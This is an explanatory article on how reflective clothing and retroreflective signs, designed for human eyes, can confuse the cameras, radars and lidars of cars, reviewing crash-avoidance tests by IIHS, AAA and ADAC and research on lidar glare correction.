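# When safety signals made for human eyes fail with machine perception

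## How safety signals work on people, and what machines do differently

Safety signals, such as reflective vests, traffic cones, flashing beacons, road signs and warning labels, warn people of a danger or direct what they do next. Engineers and regulators chose most of their colours, shapes and flash patterns because people notice and understand them. The same signals now also reach machines that sense their surroundings and act on or report what they find, such as automatic brakes, robotaxis and image classifiers.

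People and machines can respond very differently to reflective clothing. *Night-time pedestrian conspicuity* (2017) found that drivers on a closed road at night recognised a person in black clothes and a standard reflective vest from an average of 184.5 m away. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three cars towards a mannequin to test their pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which brakes when a car detects a pedestrian in its path. Under street lighting, one of the cars, a Honda CR-V, slowed for the mannequin in plain black. It never slowed for the same mannequin in a reflective running jacket. The other two cars did slow for the mannequin in the jacket, so the problem lay with the CR-V's system and not with machines in general.

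### Noticing something and recognising a person

Researchers use conspicuity to mean how readily someone who is not looking for an object will notice and recognise it. Helman (2021), in *Can you see me?*, distinguishes search conspicuity (how easily people find an object they are looking for), attention conspicuity (how well it attracts their attention when they are not looking for it) and cognitive conspicuity (whether they expected it). Helman also stresses that conspicuity depends on both the object and its background. For example, a bright yellow jacket can blend into the vehicle behind it.

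People notice things from much farther away when they are searching for them. Road workers in good protective clothing tend to believe that drivers can see them from hundreds of metres away at night, but Helman reports that the distance is often only tens of metres in measures of attention conspicuity, where drivers aren't searching for them. At 110 km/h, a car covers 50 m in about 1.6 seconds.

People miss visible things because they cannot process a whole scene at once. Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) give the example of a texting pedestrian who walks into a pole in plain view. According to the review *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, drivers give more of their limited attention to large or strongly lit objects and look at them for longer. But lighting is not the only factor. In one experiment in that review, drivers who did not know there were objects at the roadside spotted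 them only slightly earlier with high beams than with low beams.

A driver who notices a bright patch in the headlamps must still work out whether it is a bollard, a sign or a person. The placement of reflective material matters a great deal here, because people can recognise a walking person from just a few points of light moving with the joints, a pattern called biological motion. The psychologist Gunnar Johansson demonstrated this in the 1970s by attaching small lights to the joints of actors in the dark. Viewers saw a human being as soon as the lights moved. Reflective strips on a pedestrian's wrists, elbows, shoulders, knees and ankles create the same kind of display when headlamps fall on them.

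*Night-time pedestrian conspicuity* tracked the eyes of 14 young drivers to see which part of the process the strips speed up. Some pedestrians wore only the vest, and others also had strips on their joints. With the strips, drivers noticed pedestrians sooner, first looking at them after 1.1 seconds instead of 3.5. They also recognised them faster, responding after 3.4 seconds of looking instead of 6.1. The average recognition distance rose from 184.5 m to 319.1 m, and drivers could tell which way the person faced from 215.4 m instead of 95.6 m.

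One weakness of that comparison is that the pedestrians with strips wore more reflective material in total. *Pedestrian Conspicuity at Night* removes this problem by using the same amount, 304 square centimetres, in each of four layouts. In this experiment, 120 people rode along a residential street and pressed a button when they saw a pedestrian, who wore black clothes either alone or with one of the layouts. When the pedestrian walked in place, the average response distance was 113.5 m with the full set of joint strips and 88.9 m with strips on the ankles alone. When the pedestrian stood still, the full set gave 63.2 m, more than any other layout, so the human outline that the strips trace seems to help even without movement.

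The same material worn as a vest gave no measurable benefit, with a distance of 23.8 m against 30.6 m for plain black. The vest's distance was also far shorter than the 184.5 m from the closed road. The amount of material probably explains some of that gap. CEN's *prEN ISO 20471* (2026), a draft revision of the international standard for high-visibility work clothing, requires at least 1,000 square centimetres of reflective material in its lowest class, more than three times what the pedestrians on the street wore. The roads and observers also differed.

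*Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night* (Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry, 2005) reports a similar result from an earlier closed-circuit experiment, in which 10 younger and 10 older drivers responded when they recognised a pedestrian. They recognised 5% of pedestrians in the hardest condition (black clothes, low beams, oncoming glare) and all of those who wore reflective strips on their joints when there was no glare. In all three experiments, people knew that they should respond to pedestrians, so the distances measure search conspicuity. A driver who expects an empty road would do worse. The evidence that strips work better on the joints than on the torso is stronger than the evidence for any single distance, and Australia and New Zealand include the joint layout in their standard for high-visibility clothing.

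### Retroreflection and the observation angle

Reflective strips and road signs look bright at night because of retroreflection. A matt surface scatters light in all directions and a mirror reflects it at the angle at which it arrived, but a retroreflector sends it back towards its source. NMFV's *Performance of retroreflective road equipment* (2012) describes the returned light as a narrow beam around the direction of arrival.

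Sheeting manufacturers get this effect with either glass beads or tiny prisms. A bead bends the incoming ray towards a point at the back of the bead, where a layer of reflective material reflects it. The bead bends the ray again on the way out, so it leaves almost parallel to its incoming path. Each prism has three faces at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, and each face reverses one component of the ray's direction. A ray travelling along (x, y, z) therefore leaves, after three bounces, along (−x, −y, −z), which is straight back.

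A perfect retroreflector would be useless to a driver, because all the light would return to the headlamp and none would reach the eye above it. The beam needs some width. How much light the driver gets depends on the observation angle, which is the angle, measured at the reflector, between the light source and the eye or sensor that receives the returned light. For an offset between source and receiver that is small compared with the distance,

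observation angle ≈ arctan(offset / distance).

If a sign is 100 m away and a driver's eyes are 0.6 m from the headlamp, the observation angle is arctan(0.6 / 100), or about 0.34 degrees. For a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, the angle is arctan(0.02 / 100), or about 0.01 degrees, if the emitter and receiver are 2 cm apart. Both offsets are only illustrative, but the difference is thirtyfold, so the lidar's angle would probably still be smaller with quite different offsets.

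The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives 0.2 and 0.5 degrees as the standard observation angles for measuring sign sheeting. With a 0.6 m offset, a driver views a sign at 0.2 degrees from about 170 m and at 0.5 degrees from about 70 m, which are distances at which drivers use signs. The lidar in the example is inside 0.2 degrees at every distance beyond about 6 m. The standard measurements don't cover this region near the centre of the returned beam, where the light is usually strongest. A return that is too strong causes blooming, in which stray light inside the lidar creates false points and hides real ones.

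A camera behind the windscreen is in roughly the driver's position, so it receives about as much light from a sign as the driver does. The amount depends on the angle between the headlamps and the viewer, and it varies even among people. Truck drivers sit higher above their headlamps than car drivers do, and at 150 m they can receive as little as a quarter of the light that car drivers receive from the same sign.

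### What the standards measure

CEN's draft covers the material's colour and brightness, how much light it returns, and its area and placement. The colour of fluorescent yellow fabric must fall within a defined area of the colour chart, and its luminance factor (its brightness relative to a perfect white surface in the same light) must be at least 0.70. After the laboratory has rubbed, folded and washed the ordinary reflective bands, they must still return more than 100 candelas per lux per square metre at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees. The draft also warns that laboratory results may not match real conditions and that no garment guarantees visibility.

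FHWA's researchers calculated minimum levels of returned light for road signs from the luminance at which half of drivers over 55 could read or recognise a sign. They assumed a dark, straight rural road, typical low beams, and a driver at the height of a pickup or sport utility vehicle. A white-on-red sign, such as a stop sign, needed at least 35 candelas per lux per square metre for the white and 7 for the red, with the white more than three times as reflective as the red. ASTM's (2021) method for judging sheeting against typical viewing scenarios also targets the luminance that drivers observe, and ASTM notes that real roads produce a far more complicated mix of angles than the standard sets.

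The units of measurement are also based on human vision. The candela and the lux weight each wavelength by how strongly an average person sees it, so they exclude infrared light, which many lidars use. A garment can therefore meet every numerical requirement in the standard without anyone having measured how much light such a lidar will receive from it.

Rules for traffic signs have begun to account for machines. FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023), the national manual on traffic signs, signals and markings, still says designs should draw attention, carry a clear meaning and leave enough time to respond, but it now lists driving automation systems among the users a sign may address. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), California's version of the manual's advice, suggests wider reflective material on cones and similar devices in road works to help vehicle sensors.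 It also requires that any machine-readable graphic on a sign be invisible to people, but it does not specify how much light must be returned to a camera or lidar. TxDOT, the Texas transport department, says agencies need not follow such provisions.

### What machines record

A camera records how much red, green and blue light falls on each pixel during a short exposure. At night, a reflective strip lit by headlamps may appear as a plain white patch while the dark clothes around it merge with the road.

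A lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity, which measures how much of the pulse came back. Fluorescent colour works by giving off visible light, so it does not make an object easier for an infrared lidar to detect.

Radar sends out radio waves and records the distance, rough direction and relative speed of whatever reflects them. Metal returns a strong echo and a human body a much weaker one. Car radars use waves about 4 mm long. The glass beads in a reflective strip are a fraction of a millimetre across, far too small to send those waves back, so the strip makes little difference to the echo.

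Software has to identify signs and pedestrians in this raw data. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (Neel, Darwesh and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple program that found road signs in lidar data for a campus shuttle in Texas. The program kept points with an intensity of at least 85 on the sensor's own scale, dropped any with fewer than three neighbours within half a metre, and then looked for a flat surface that faced the shuttle. It detected signs up to 20 m away, but reliably only within 10 m, where a sign produced about 40 points and an octagonal stop sign appeared as a hexagon. The program works because sign makers already use material that reflects light back to its source. However, it doesn't check for red or for the word "stop", and Neel and colleagues concluded that they would need a camera to tell one sign from another.

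### How an object detector decides

An object detector does a similar job on camera images, using rules learned from examples rather than written by hand. Developers collect many thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, cars and signs. During training, the software compares its own boxes with the ones people drew and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error.

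In use, the detector runs each new image through layers of filters. The early layers respond to edges and patches, and the later ones to larger arrangements such as a head above shoulders. The detector then proposes boxes around possible objects, gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each type of object, and discards those below its detection threshold. Finally, it merges boxes that overlap. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector reports a pedestrian who scores 0.52 to the software that controls the brakes but discards one who scores 0.48, although the two images may look the same to a person.

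Lowering the threshold lets the detector catch some of the pedestrians it missed, but it also causes more false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for shadows is dangerous too. Designers therefore often require more than one detection, for example across several frames or from two sensors, before the car acts. A detector can also give a high score to a wrong answer, especially on images unlike those in its training set, so the score is not a reliable probability.

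This differs from human salience, in which bright or moving things draw the eye first. A detector applies the same filters to every part of the image, so it doesn't have to choose where to look. That is a clear advantage in one respect, because a working camera does not look away. Helman notes that drivers or pedestrians who "failed to look properly" make up nearly half of the contributory factors that British records assign to collisions.

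Brightness and movement help a detector only to the extent that they were paired with the right label during training. If the training images contain few people who appear as bright bars on a black background, the detector won't have learned to give such a figure a high score, and the bars may break up the outline it did learn to rely on. Motion may not help either, because a human viewer takes about a second to combine the moving bars into a walking person, and a detector that processes one frame at a time can't combine them at all.

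### Where a signal can fail

According to CEN's draft, a human observer has to perceive the wearer, recognise the wearer and then take avoiding action. A signal to a machine can fail at any of the same three steps.

In a sensing failure, the sensor's data lack the signal or contain a corrupted version of it. The light may miss the receiver, arrive between two exposures, or flood the sensor, as in blooming. In a recognition failure, the data are good enough but the software misinterprets them, as when it mistakes a person for a post or gives the person a score below the threshold. In a decision failure, the software identifies the signal correctly but the system responds wrongly, as when a car registers a stop sign and drives on.

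A camera's failure to capture a person and the software's failure to recognize one can look identical from the outside. Kidd and Spivey measured how much each car slowed, which is what matters to a pedestrian, but a speed trace cannot show whether glare from the jacket hid the figure from the Honda's camera or whether the software had a clear image and scored it too low. Telling these apart requires the camera's recordings or the software's internal scores. The remedies also differ, since better training will not restore light that the sensor never captured.

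## Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) works worst on dark roads, where most people who wear reflective clothing expect the clothing to protect them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that cars with PAEB have 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that the benefit is negligible on dark roads. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that with PAEB, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial lighting, but that it made no difference on unlit roads at night.

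Reflective clothing could in principle close part of that gap, because it sends far more light back to the car. An insurers' research institute and two motoring clubs have tested this with mannequins. In each series of tests, at least one car that braked for a mannequin in plain clothes failed to brake in time for one in reflective clothes.

### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. All three braking systems used at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin moved across the road, from the near side in some runs and the far side in others. If the car did not brake, it would hit the mannequin a quarter of the way across its front.

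The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. This last layout is the one that produces biological motion for a human driver. The researchers tested every outfit with low beams at three levels of road lighting: none, 10 lux, and the 20 lux that the US government recommends at crossings. They also tested high beams, but only with the black clothes on an unlit road.

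That makes 26 conditions for each car. Kidd and Spivey planned up to three runs in each, and stopped early when two runs in a row gave a clear answer, either a cut of no more than 3 km/h or one of at least 37 km/h. The total came to 167 runs, or just over two per condition. For each run they calculated

speed reduction = (speed when braking began − speed at impact) / speed when braking began,

so that anything below 100% means a collision.

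The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the runs, but the average hides a wide spread. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its 53 runs, the Honda in 84% of 55 and the Mazda in 88% of 59. The Mazda collided slightly more often than the Honda and yet slowed more, by 41% on average against 22%. These are the average speed reductions for the two cars that struggled:

| Clothing and headlamps | Honda, unlit road | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit road | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
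|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White, low beams | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black, high beams | 40% | – | – | 68% | – | – |

The Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips. On the unlit road with low beams, it did not slow for black or white clothes either, so those runs cannot show any effect of reflective material. Braking was worse with reflective material only under road lighting, and even there the difference from black clothes was small at 10 lux, where the Honda slowed by 9% for black and 0% for the jacket. White clothes give the clearest contrast, since at 10 lux the Honda slowed by 95% for a mannequin in white and not at all for the same mannequin in a reflective jacket.

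The Mazda did not slow for the strips at any light level, although it slowed for every other outfit. On the unlit road, it cut its speed by 53% for the jacket and 30% for black clothes. Starting from 40 km/h, that is roughly the difference between hitting someone at 19 km/h and at 28 km/h. It also slowed more for the jacket at 10 lux, but at 20 lux the order reversed, because the Mazda improved a great deal with black clothes and hardly at all with the jacket.

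The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one with the strips at 10 lux. Its average speed reduction in that condition was 82%. A single collision isn't enough to show that the strips impaired its braking.

IIHS opened its announcement by warning that clothing which makes pedestrians stand out to drivers "may make them invisible" to crash prevention systems. This fairly describes the results for the Mazda with the strips and the Honda under street lighting, but it is wrong for the Mazda with the jacket on a dark road and for the Subaru with any of the clothing. The data do support the narrower conclusion that David Harkey, the institute's president, drew in the same announcement, which is that some carmakers need to adjust their systems.

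Small differences in the table are unreliable. The Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10 lux, which is odd if more light helps, but with only a handful of runs this may be chance. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because they had only three cars, which behaved very differently. The result for the strips is harder to dismiss, since neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked for them from either side of the road at any of the three light levels. Because the Mazda slowed for black clothes at every light level, its failure to brake for the strips is strong evidence that clothing had an effect.

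Nobody tested the reflective outfits with high beams. High beams helped both cars with the black clothes, but they would also have made the jacket and strips reflect more light, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

IIHS had previously rated the CR-V "advanced" and the Forester "superior", the top rating, in its night test, but had not rated the CX-5. The mannequins in that test wear a black shirt and blue trousers, so a buyer could use the CR-V's rating to judge how it brakes for a person dressed that way, but not for a road worker.

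### Road workers' clothing at night

The IIHS test used reflective strips on black fabric, but road workers usually wear bright orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey raised the possibility that strips on a brighter garment would keep the human form intact. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) dressed an adult mannequin in real work clothing, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met Class 3 of the US standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

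AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 cars: a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. The cars drove at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting, and the mannequin crossed at 5 km/h with its legs moving. The driver held that speed until the car gave a collision warning, then released the accelerator within half a second and did not touch the brake. Each car made five valid runs for each type of clothing on the mannequin. The numbers below are counts of the night runs in which the car avoided the mannequin.

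| Car | Plain clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four cars | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When the mannequin wore plain clothing, the Accord (top row) warned and braked in three of five runs, avoiding the mannequin twice and hitting it once at 17.5 km/h instead of 40. When the mannequin wore high-visibility clothing, the Accord did not warn or brake in any of the five runs and hit it at full speed each time. The clothing made no difference to the total in the bottom row because the Malibu's and the Tesla's better results with high-visibility clothing offset the Accord's worse ones.

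Five runs in each type of clothing prove very little, however. If the clothing had no effect, the Accord's three responses would have fallen at random among its ten night runs. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten, ten put all three responses in the plain-clothing runs and another ten put all three in the high-visibility runs, so chance alone would produce a split this lopsided in 20 cases out of 120. This calculation, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a system that responds 45% of the time would miss all five runs in about one of every twenty sets of five. The Malibu's improvement from one response to three is even weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.52.

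The CR-V's results make the Accord's more believable, because a different team tested the CR-V with different reflective clothing and it never slowed either. The two Hondas may not share the same camera or software, and the CR-V slowed for black clothes only with street lighting or high beams, while the Accord sometimes slowed for them with low beams alone. Still, two independent tests in which the car never slowed for reflective clothing are better evidence than five runs of one car.

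The Malibu warned the driver sooner when the mannequin wore high-visibility clothing, at an average distance of 14.3 m, compared with 10.8 m in the four plain-clothing runs where it gave a warning. But in the two runs with the earliest warnings, at 15.8 m and 18.1 m, it braked latest, at 6.5 m and 6.1 m, and both runs ended in a collision. The system had detected some danger in good time in those runs, so the reflective clothing did not hide the mannequin from it. A later step in the system delayed the braking, perhaps because the car must be more certain that it has detected a pedestrian before it brakes than before it sounds a warning.

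AAA repeated the comparison in daylight. The cars avoided the mannequin in 18 of 20 runs when it wore plain clothing and in 19 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothing. The Honda, the Toyota and the Chevrolet avoided it every time. With the mannequin in plain clothing, the Tesla gave a warning in all five runs but never braked automatically. It stopped short in three of those runs only because an electric car slows itself when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h in the other two. With the mannequin in high-visibility clothing, the Tesla braked automatically in all five runs and avoided it in four.

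The Accord avoided the same mannequin in the same clothes in all five daylight runs, so the garment's cut and fluorescent colour cannot be enough to defeat the system. If the clothing did cause the failures at night, the reason must be how it looks in headlamps, when the reflective parts shine and most of the rest is dark.

These cars are also much better at night than their predecessors. In 2019 AAA ran the same test on earlier versions of all four models, and none of them warned, braked or avoided the mannequin in any of 16 runs. Findings about one model year can go out of date quickly, because later versions may perform better or worse.

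### Six newer cars in Germany

The problem persisted in October 2026, when the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six current cars: a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. The club announced the test in a press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* ("ADAC study shows dangerous safety gap in emergency braking assistants", 2026).

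*ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six cars braked in time for an adult mannequin in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the mannequin wore standard reflective work clothing instead, almost all of them braked too late or not at all. Every car also detected a child mannequin in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothes and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothes who ran out from behind a parked car.

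ADAC based its runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results can't be used to rank the six cars. They are more useful for comparing outfits in the same car, and they are the broadest evidence so far for that comparison because the failures extend across several manufacturers from three continents. Without the number of runs behind each result, readers can't tell how consistent the failures were.

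Both the vest and the work clothing reflect headlamp light strongly, yet the systems responded to them differently, so reflective material alone did not cause the failures. Work clothing usually has more reflective material, with some on the sleeves and trouser legs as well as the chest. Either the amount or the layout could matter.

The comparison for children is harder to interpret because ADAC changed the clothes and added a bag at the same time. A bag can delay a car's warning even without reflective material. In track tests with cars from 2019 to 2021, Transport Canada, the country's transport department, put a backpack on a child mannequin wearing a hat and blue jacket. Four of the five cars tested with it warned later than they did for the standard mannequin.

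None of ADAC's six cars had appeared in the American tests. The closest comparison is between two Teslas. The Model 3 did well in AAA's test with an adult in work clothing, while the Model Y failed ADAC's test with a child in reflective clothes behind the parked car. A child emerging from behind a car gives the system much less time to react than an adult crossing in the open, which may explain the difference as well as clothing does.

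### Why some systems miss reflective clothing

All the testers measured the cars only from outside, so they can propose causes but have not directly tested any of them.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may register strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of one whole person. The Mazda's behaviour fits this explanation well. It slowed for the jacket, which lights up as one large shape, but never for the strips, which leave dark gaps between the limbs. ADAC's results for the vest and the work clothing also fit, if the extra bands on the arms and legs made the difference.

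Transport Canada's tests give this idea some indirect support. The department and its contractor made more than 1,000 runs with 13 cars, adding hats, jackets, bags, umbrellas and a scooter to the mannequins and using a snow background in some runs. The colour of the clothing had no significant effect, but changes to the silhouette often did. An adult mannequin with a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella led to more collisions in all five cars tested with it. A scooter, which leaves the outline of the body mostly intact, did not increase collisions in either of the two cars tested with it. Four out of five cars also hit the adult mannequin more often against snow, which changes the contrast with the background.

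A person's outline clearly affects many of these systems. But no outfit in the Canadian tests was reflective, each car was tested with only some of the variations, and most comparisons rest on about five runs. The effect also varied with the change of outline. In tests with a hat, dark jacket and bag but no umbrella, three cars all warned earlier than usual, but only two of them avoided every collision, and the third avoided none.

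The outline explanation also does not easily account for the Honda CR-V, which missed the jacket as well as the strips. The jacket may have failed because it lights up the chest and arms but leaves the legs dark, which cuts the figure in half. But an explanation that can be adjusted to fit almost any reflective garment is hard to prove wrong. A better test would keep the amount of reflective material the same and change only its layout, as researchers did for human observers on a residential street. If a car brakes for one large patch but not for the same area cut into strips, the layout is the cause.

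Another possible cause is a sensing failure. Glare from a bright strip may spill over the surrounding pixels, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the face, hands and dark clothes appear even darker in the image.

The Accord's good results in daylight fit this explanation, but they fit a broken outline equally well, since both problems need headlamps and darkness. The Mazda's results count against glare as a general cause. The running jacket probably returned more light in total than a few narrow strips, so if glare were the problem, the Mazda should have done worse with the jacket. Glare remains possible for the Honda, which missed both.

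Radar complicates both accounts. Two of the three IIHS cars had it, so at least one of the two that did not brake for the mannequin in reflective strips must have had it. Reflective strips barely change a radar echo, so the mannequin should have returned about the same echo in every outfit. If the echo was strong enough for braking in another outfit, it was probably strong enough with the strips too, but the car did not brake. The likely reason is that its designers required the camera to confirm a pedestrian before the car would brake, to avoid false alarms from the many harmless objects that also reflect radar. Under such a rule, the car does not brake if the camera fails to recognize the pedestrian, even when the radar detects something there.

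The remaining explanation is narrow training or tuning. A detector's training images may include few people in reflective clothing, and at night many of the bright bars and patches beside a road belong to posts, cones and signs, for which a car should not brake. A detector trained on such scenes could learn to treat bright bands as evidence that an object is not a pedestrian. Kidd and Spivey add that the standard test mannequins may encourage narrow designs. According to Hesse, ADAC suspects the software's classification of road users more than the sensors, and thinks that updates might fix many of the problems.

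That is only a suspicion. The Subaru and the Camry show that a car on sale today can handle reflective clothing, but they may differ from the Hondas in both cameras and training, so they don't isolate the cause. A software update could. If a carmaker retrained its detector on people in reflective clothing and changed nothing else, and the same car then braked for the mannequin, the camera must already have been recording enough information. AAA has asked manufacturers to train their systems to recognize emergency road workers and others in high-visibility clothing. Test results from before and after such an update would be the most useful data Honda or Mazda could publish.

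### What carmakers and safety bodies advise

Mazda and Honda have said little about the results so far. Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the IIHS results, with special attention to pedestrians at night (*Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People*). Honda said it would study the results of the "non-standard" testing to improve future models. No standard test used these outfits, so the term is accurate, but it doesn't address the finding. Neither company disputed the results, offered a cause or promised an update for cars already on the road.

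Crash records can't yet show how many people this affects. The IIHS and CHOP figures compare crashes by lighting and speed, but not by pedestrian clothing. To measure clothing's effect, analysts would need to know what each injured pedestrian wore, whether the car had PAEB, and how often people in similar clothing crossed in front of such cars without being hit. The lack of benefit on unlit roads isn't evidence of a clothing effect either, because several of the tested cars also failed to detect mannequins in plain dark clothes there.

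Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should keep advising people to wear reflective clothing, especially strips on the joints and limbs. AAA and ADAC agree that pedestrians should keep wearing it. The distances measured in tests support this advice. AAA's Camry, the most reliable of its four cars at night, warned the driver from roughly 22 m and braked from about 13 m. People who were watching for pedestrians on a residential street responded to joint strips from more than 100 m. An attentive driver can therefore react to the strips long before an automatic brake would act, even in a car whose system does not respond to them. The danger is greatest when the driver is not looking, which is when automatic braking is supposed to take over.

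## Reflective signs and vests seen by lidar

A lidar supplies its own light, so it can measure distances on a completely dark road and should be a good backup for a camera that misses reflective clothing at night. But a retroreflector sends light back towards its source, and the lidar sits near the centre of that returning beam. The return can therefore be orders of magnitude stronger than any other in the scene, which overloads some receivers.

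### What a strong return does inside the sensor

A lidar's pulse lasts a few nanoseconds, and the distance to whatever reflects it is

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2,

so an error of one nanosecond shifts an object by 15 cm. Many newer lidars are solid-state arrays, which work much like a camera. One lens focuses the returning light onto a grid of pixels, and each pixel measures the distance in its own direction.

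With any lens, some light bounces between the lens and the sensor or scatters off the glass, and lands on pixels that cover other parts of the scene. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) calls this internal-multipath glare, also known as blooming.

Stray light inside the sensor is usually several orders of magnitude fainter than the return that causes it, so a brick wall or a tree doesn't produce false points. A stop sign returns so much light that even the stray fraction can be brighter than an ordinary echo, and the lidar then records points where there is nothing. The stray light travels very little extra distance inside the sensor, so it arrives at almost the same time as the main return. A sign 30 m away can therefore spread into a sheet of points at the same distance.

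Stray light from a sign can also hide real objects. A pixel aimed at a person beside the sign receives both the person's echo and stray light from the sign. If the stray light is stronger and the lidar reports only the strongest echo, the person disappears from the point cloud. If the person and the sign are at the same distance, the two echoes overlap in time, so even a lidar that reports several echoes can't easily separate them. Gump and colleagues warn that a car could brake for a phantom wall caused by overhead signs, or that a child beneath a stop sign could be hidden from the lidar, but they don't cite recorded incidents.

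Larger reflectors caused more glare in the tests, but even one that covered a single pixel affected neighbouring pixels. Yellow, red, orange and white reflectors behaved almost identically, so the red of a stop sign, which matters so much to a driver, makes no practical difference to the glare.

Photon pileup also distorts the return from the sign itself. Many solid-state lidars use single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs), detectors so sensitive that one photon can trigger them. After each detection, a SPAD switches off for several nanoseconds, called its dead time. When the echo is weak, few photons arrive during the dead time, so the SPAD rarely misses any. The photons it detects may come from any part of the pulse, and over many pulses they build up a histogram with the pulse's true shape. When the echo is very strong, a photon from the front of the pulse triggers the SPAD almost every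 time, and the SPAD misses the rest. The histogram shrinks to a narrow spike that comes too early and contains too few photons.

The lidar then underestimates the sign's brightness and distance. If pileup makes the average arrival time 2 nanoseconds earlier, the sign appears 30 cm too close.

*VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the combined effect of pileup and glare. It compares a simulated copy of a commercial SPAD lidar with the real device in a laboratory scene with a reflective sign. Adding pileup, glare and the measured shape of the lidar's pulse reduced the simulation's root-mean-square depth error by about 1.53 m. That is a large correction for an indoor scene, but the team chose the scene to provoke both pileup and glare, and tested only one device. The work also isn't independent of the glare research, because Gump is an author of both papers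 and they used the same model of lidar.

### Predicting the glare and removing it

Gump and colleagues describe glare with a linear model. In simplified form, it is

yᵢ(t) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + nᵢ(t).

Here yᵢ(t) is the light that pixel i receives at time t, and xⱼ(t) is the light that pixel j would receive without glare. The factor aᵢⱼ is the share of pixel j's light that lands on pixel i, and nᵢ(t) is noise, including background light. The sum runs over all pixels. The aᵢⱼ values together form the glare spread function.

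Suppose a sign returns 100,000 times as much light as a dark coat, and one ten-thousandth of the light that should reach one sign pixel lands on a pixel aimed at the coat. The glare at that pixel would be ten times as strong as the coat's own echo. These numbers are illustrative, and a real sign covers many pixels, each of which adds to the glare.

In this model, the glare spread function depends on the lens and sensor but not on the scene, so engineers can measure it once and apply it to any mixture of signs, cones and vests. Gump and colleagues measured it by turning off the lidar's laser and shining a small infrared torch at the sensor from 49 positions in its field of view.

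Software for ordinary photographs already uses this kind of model to calculate glare and subtract it. In a SPAD lidar, pileup spoils the calculation because the sign's histogram records too little light and places it too early. The predicted glare is then too weak and at the wrong distance. To confirm this, the team covered the laser with a dark filter that cut its output by a factor of 10,000. The photographic method worked on a stop sign with the filter in place and failed without it. The filter is impractical because it would also make the echoes from ordinary objects too weak to detect.

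Their own method corrects the pileup first. It takes the three strongest echoes at each pixel and estimates each one's true brightness from how tightly its photons bunch together, since a stronger echo produces a narrower spike. That brightness also determines how far to correct the distance. The software then predicts how much glare should reach the pixel at the time of each echo, and checks whether the pixel detected more light than glare alone would explain. If the lidar sends N pulses, the model predicts G glare photons and the pixel detects Y photons, the confidence score is

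C = −ln P(Y) when Y ≥ G, and C = 0 when Y < G,

where P(Y) is the binomial probability of detecting exactly Y photons in N pulses if each pulse has a chance G/N of producing one. With 1,000 pulses and 50 predicted glare photons, an echo of 52 photons scores about 3 and an echo of 100 photons scores about 24. The software keeps the echo with the highest score at each pixel.

The team tried this on a commercial evaluation kit with 192 by 256 pixels. Their scenes contained a stop sign, a licence plate, traffic cones, a traffic drum and a high-visibility vest, alone or together. To find the true distances, they covered the reflective surfaces with black paper and tape and measured again. They scored each corrected depth map by its root-mean-square error and the share of pixels within 1% of the true distance.

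The method substantially reduced the false points while keeping the real surfaces. The hardest scene had a black mannequin, representing a child crossing the road, at the same distance as the stop sign and the drum. The software recovered the mannequin from the glare. It also removed the glare from a vest without removing the person-shaped figure wearing it. Simpler filters that delete everything near a bright reflector can delete the person too, which would be worse than leaving the false points in.

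For comparison, the team rebuilt an earlier neural-network method and trained it on 300 synthetic examples. It struggled with the cones and the vest because its training was based on simple shapes such as octagons and rectangles. The comparison is a little unfair to neural networks in general, since 300 examples is a very small training set.

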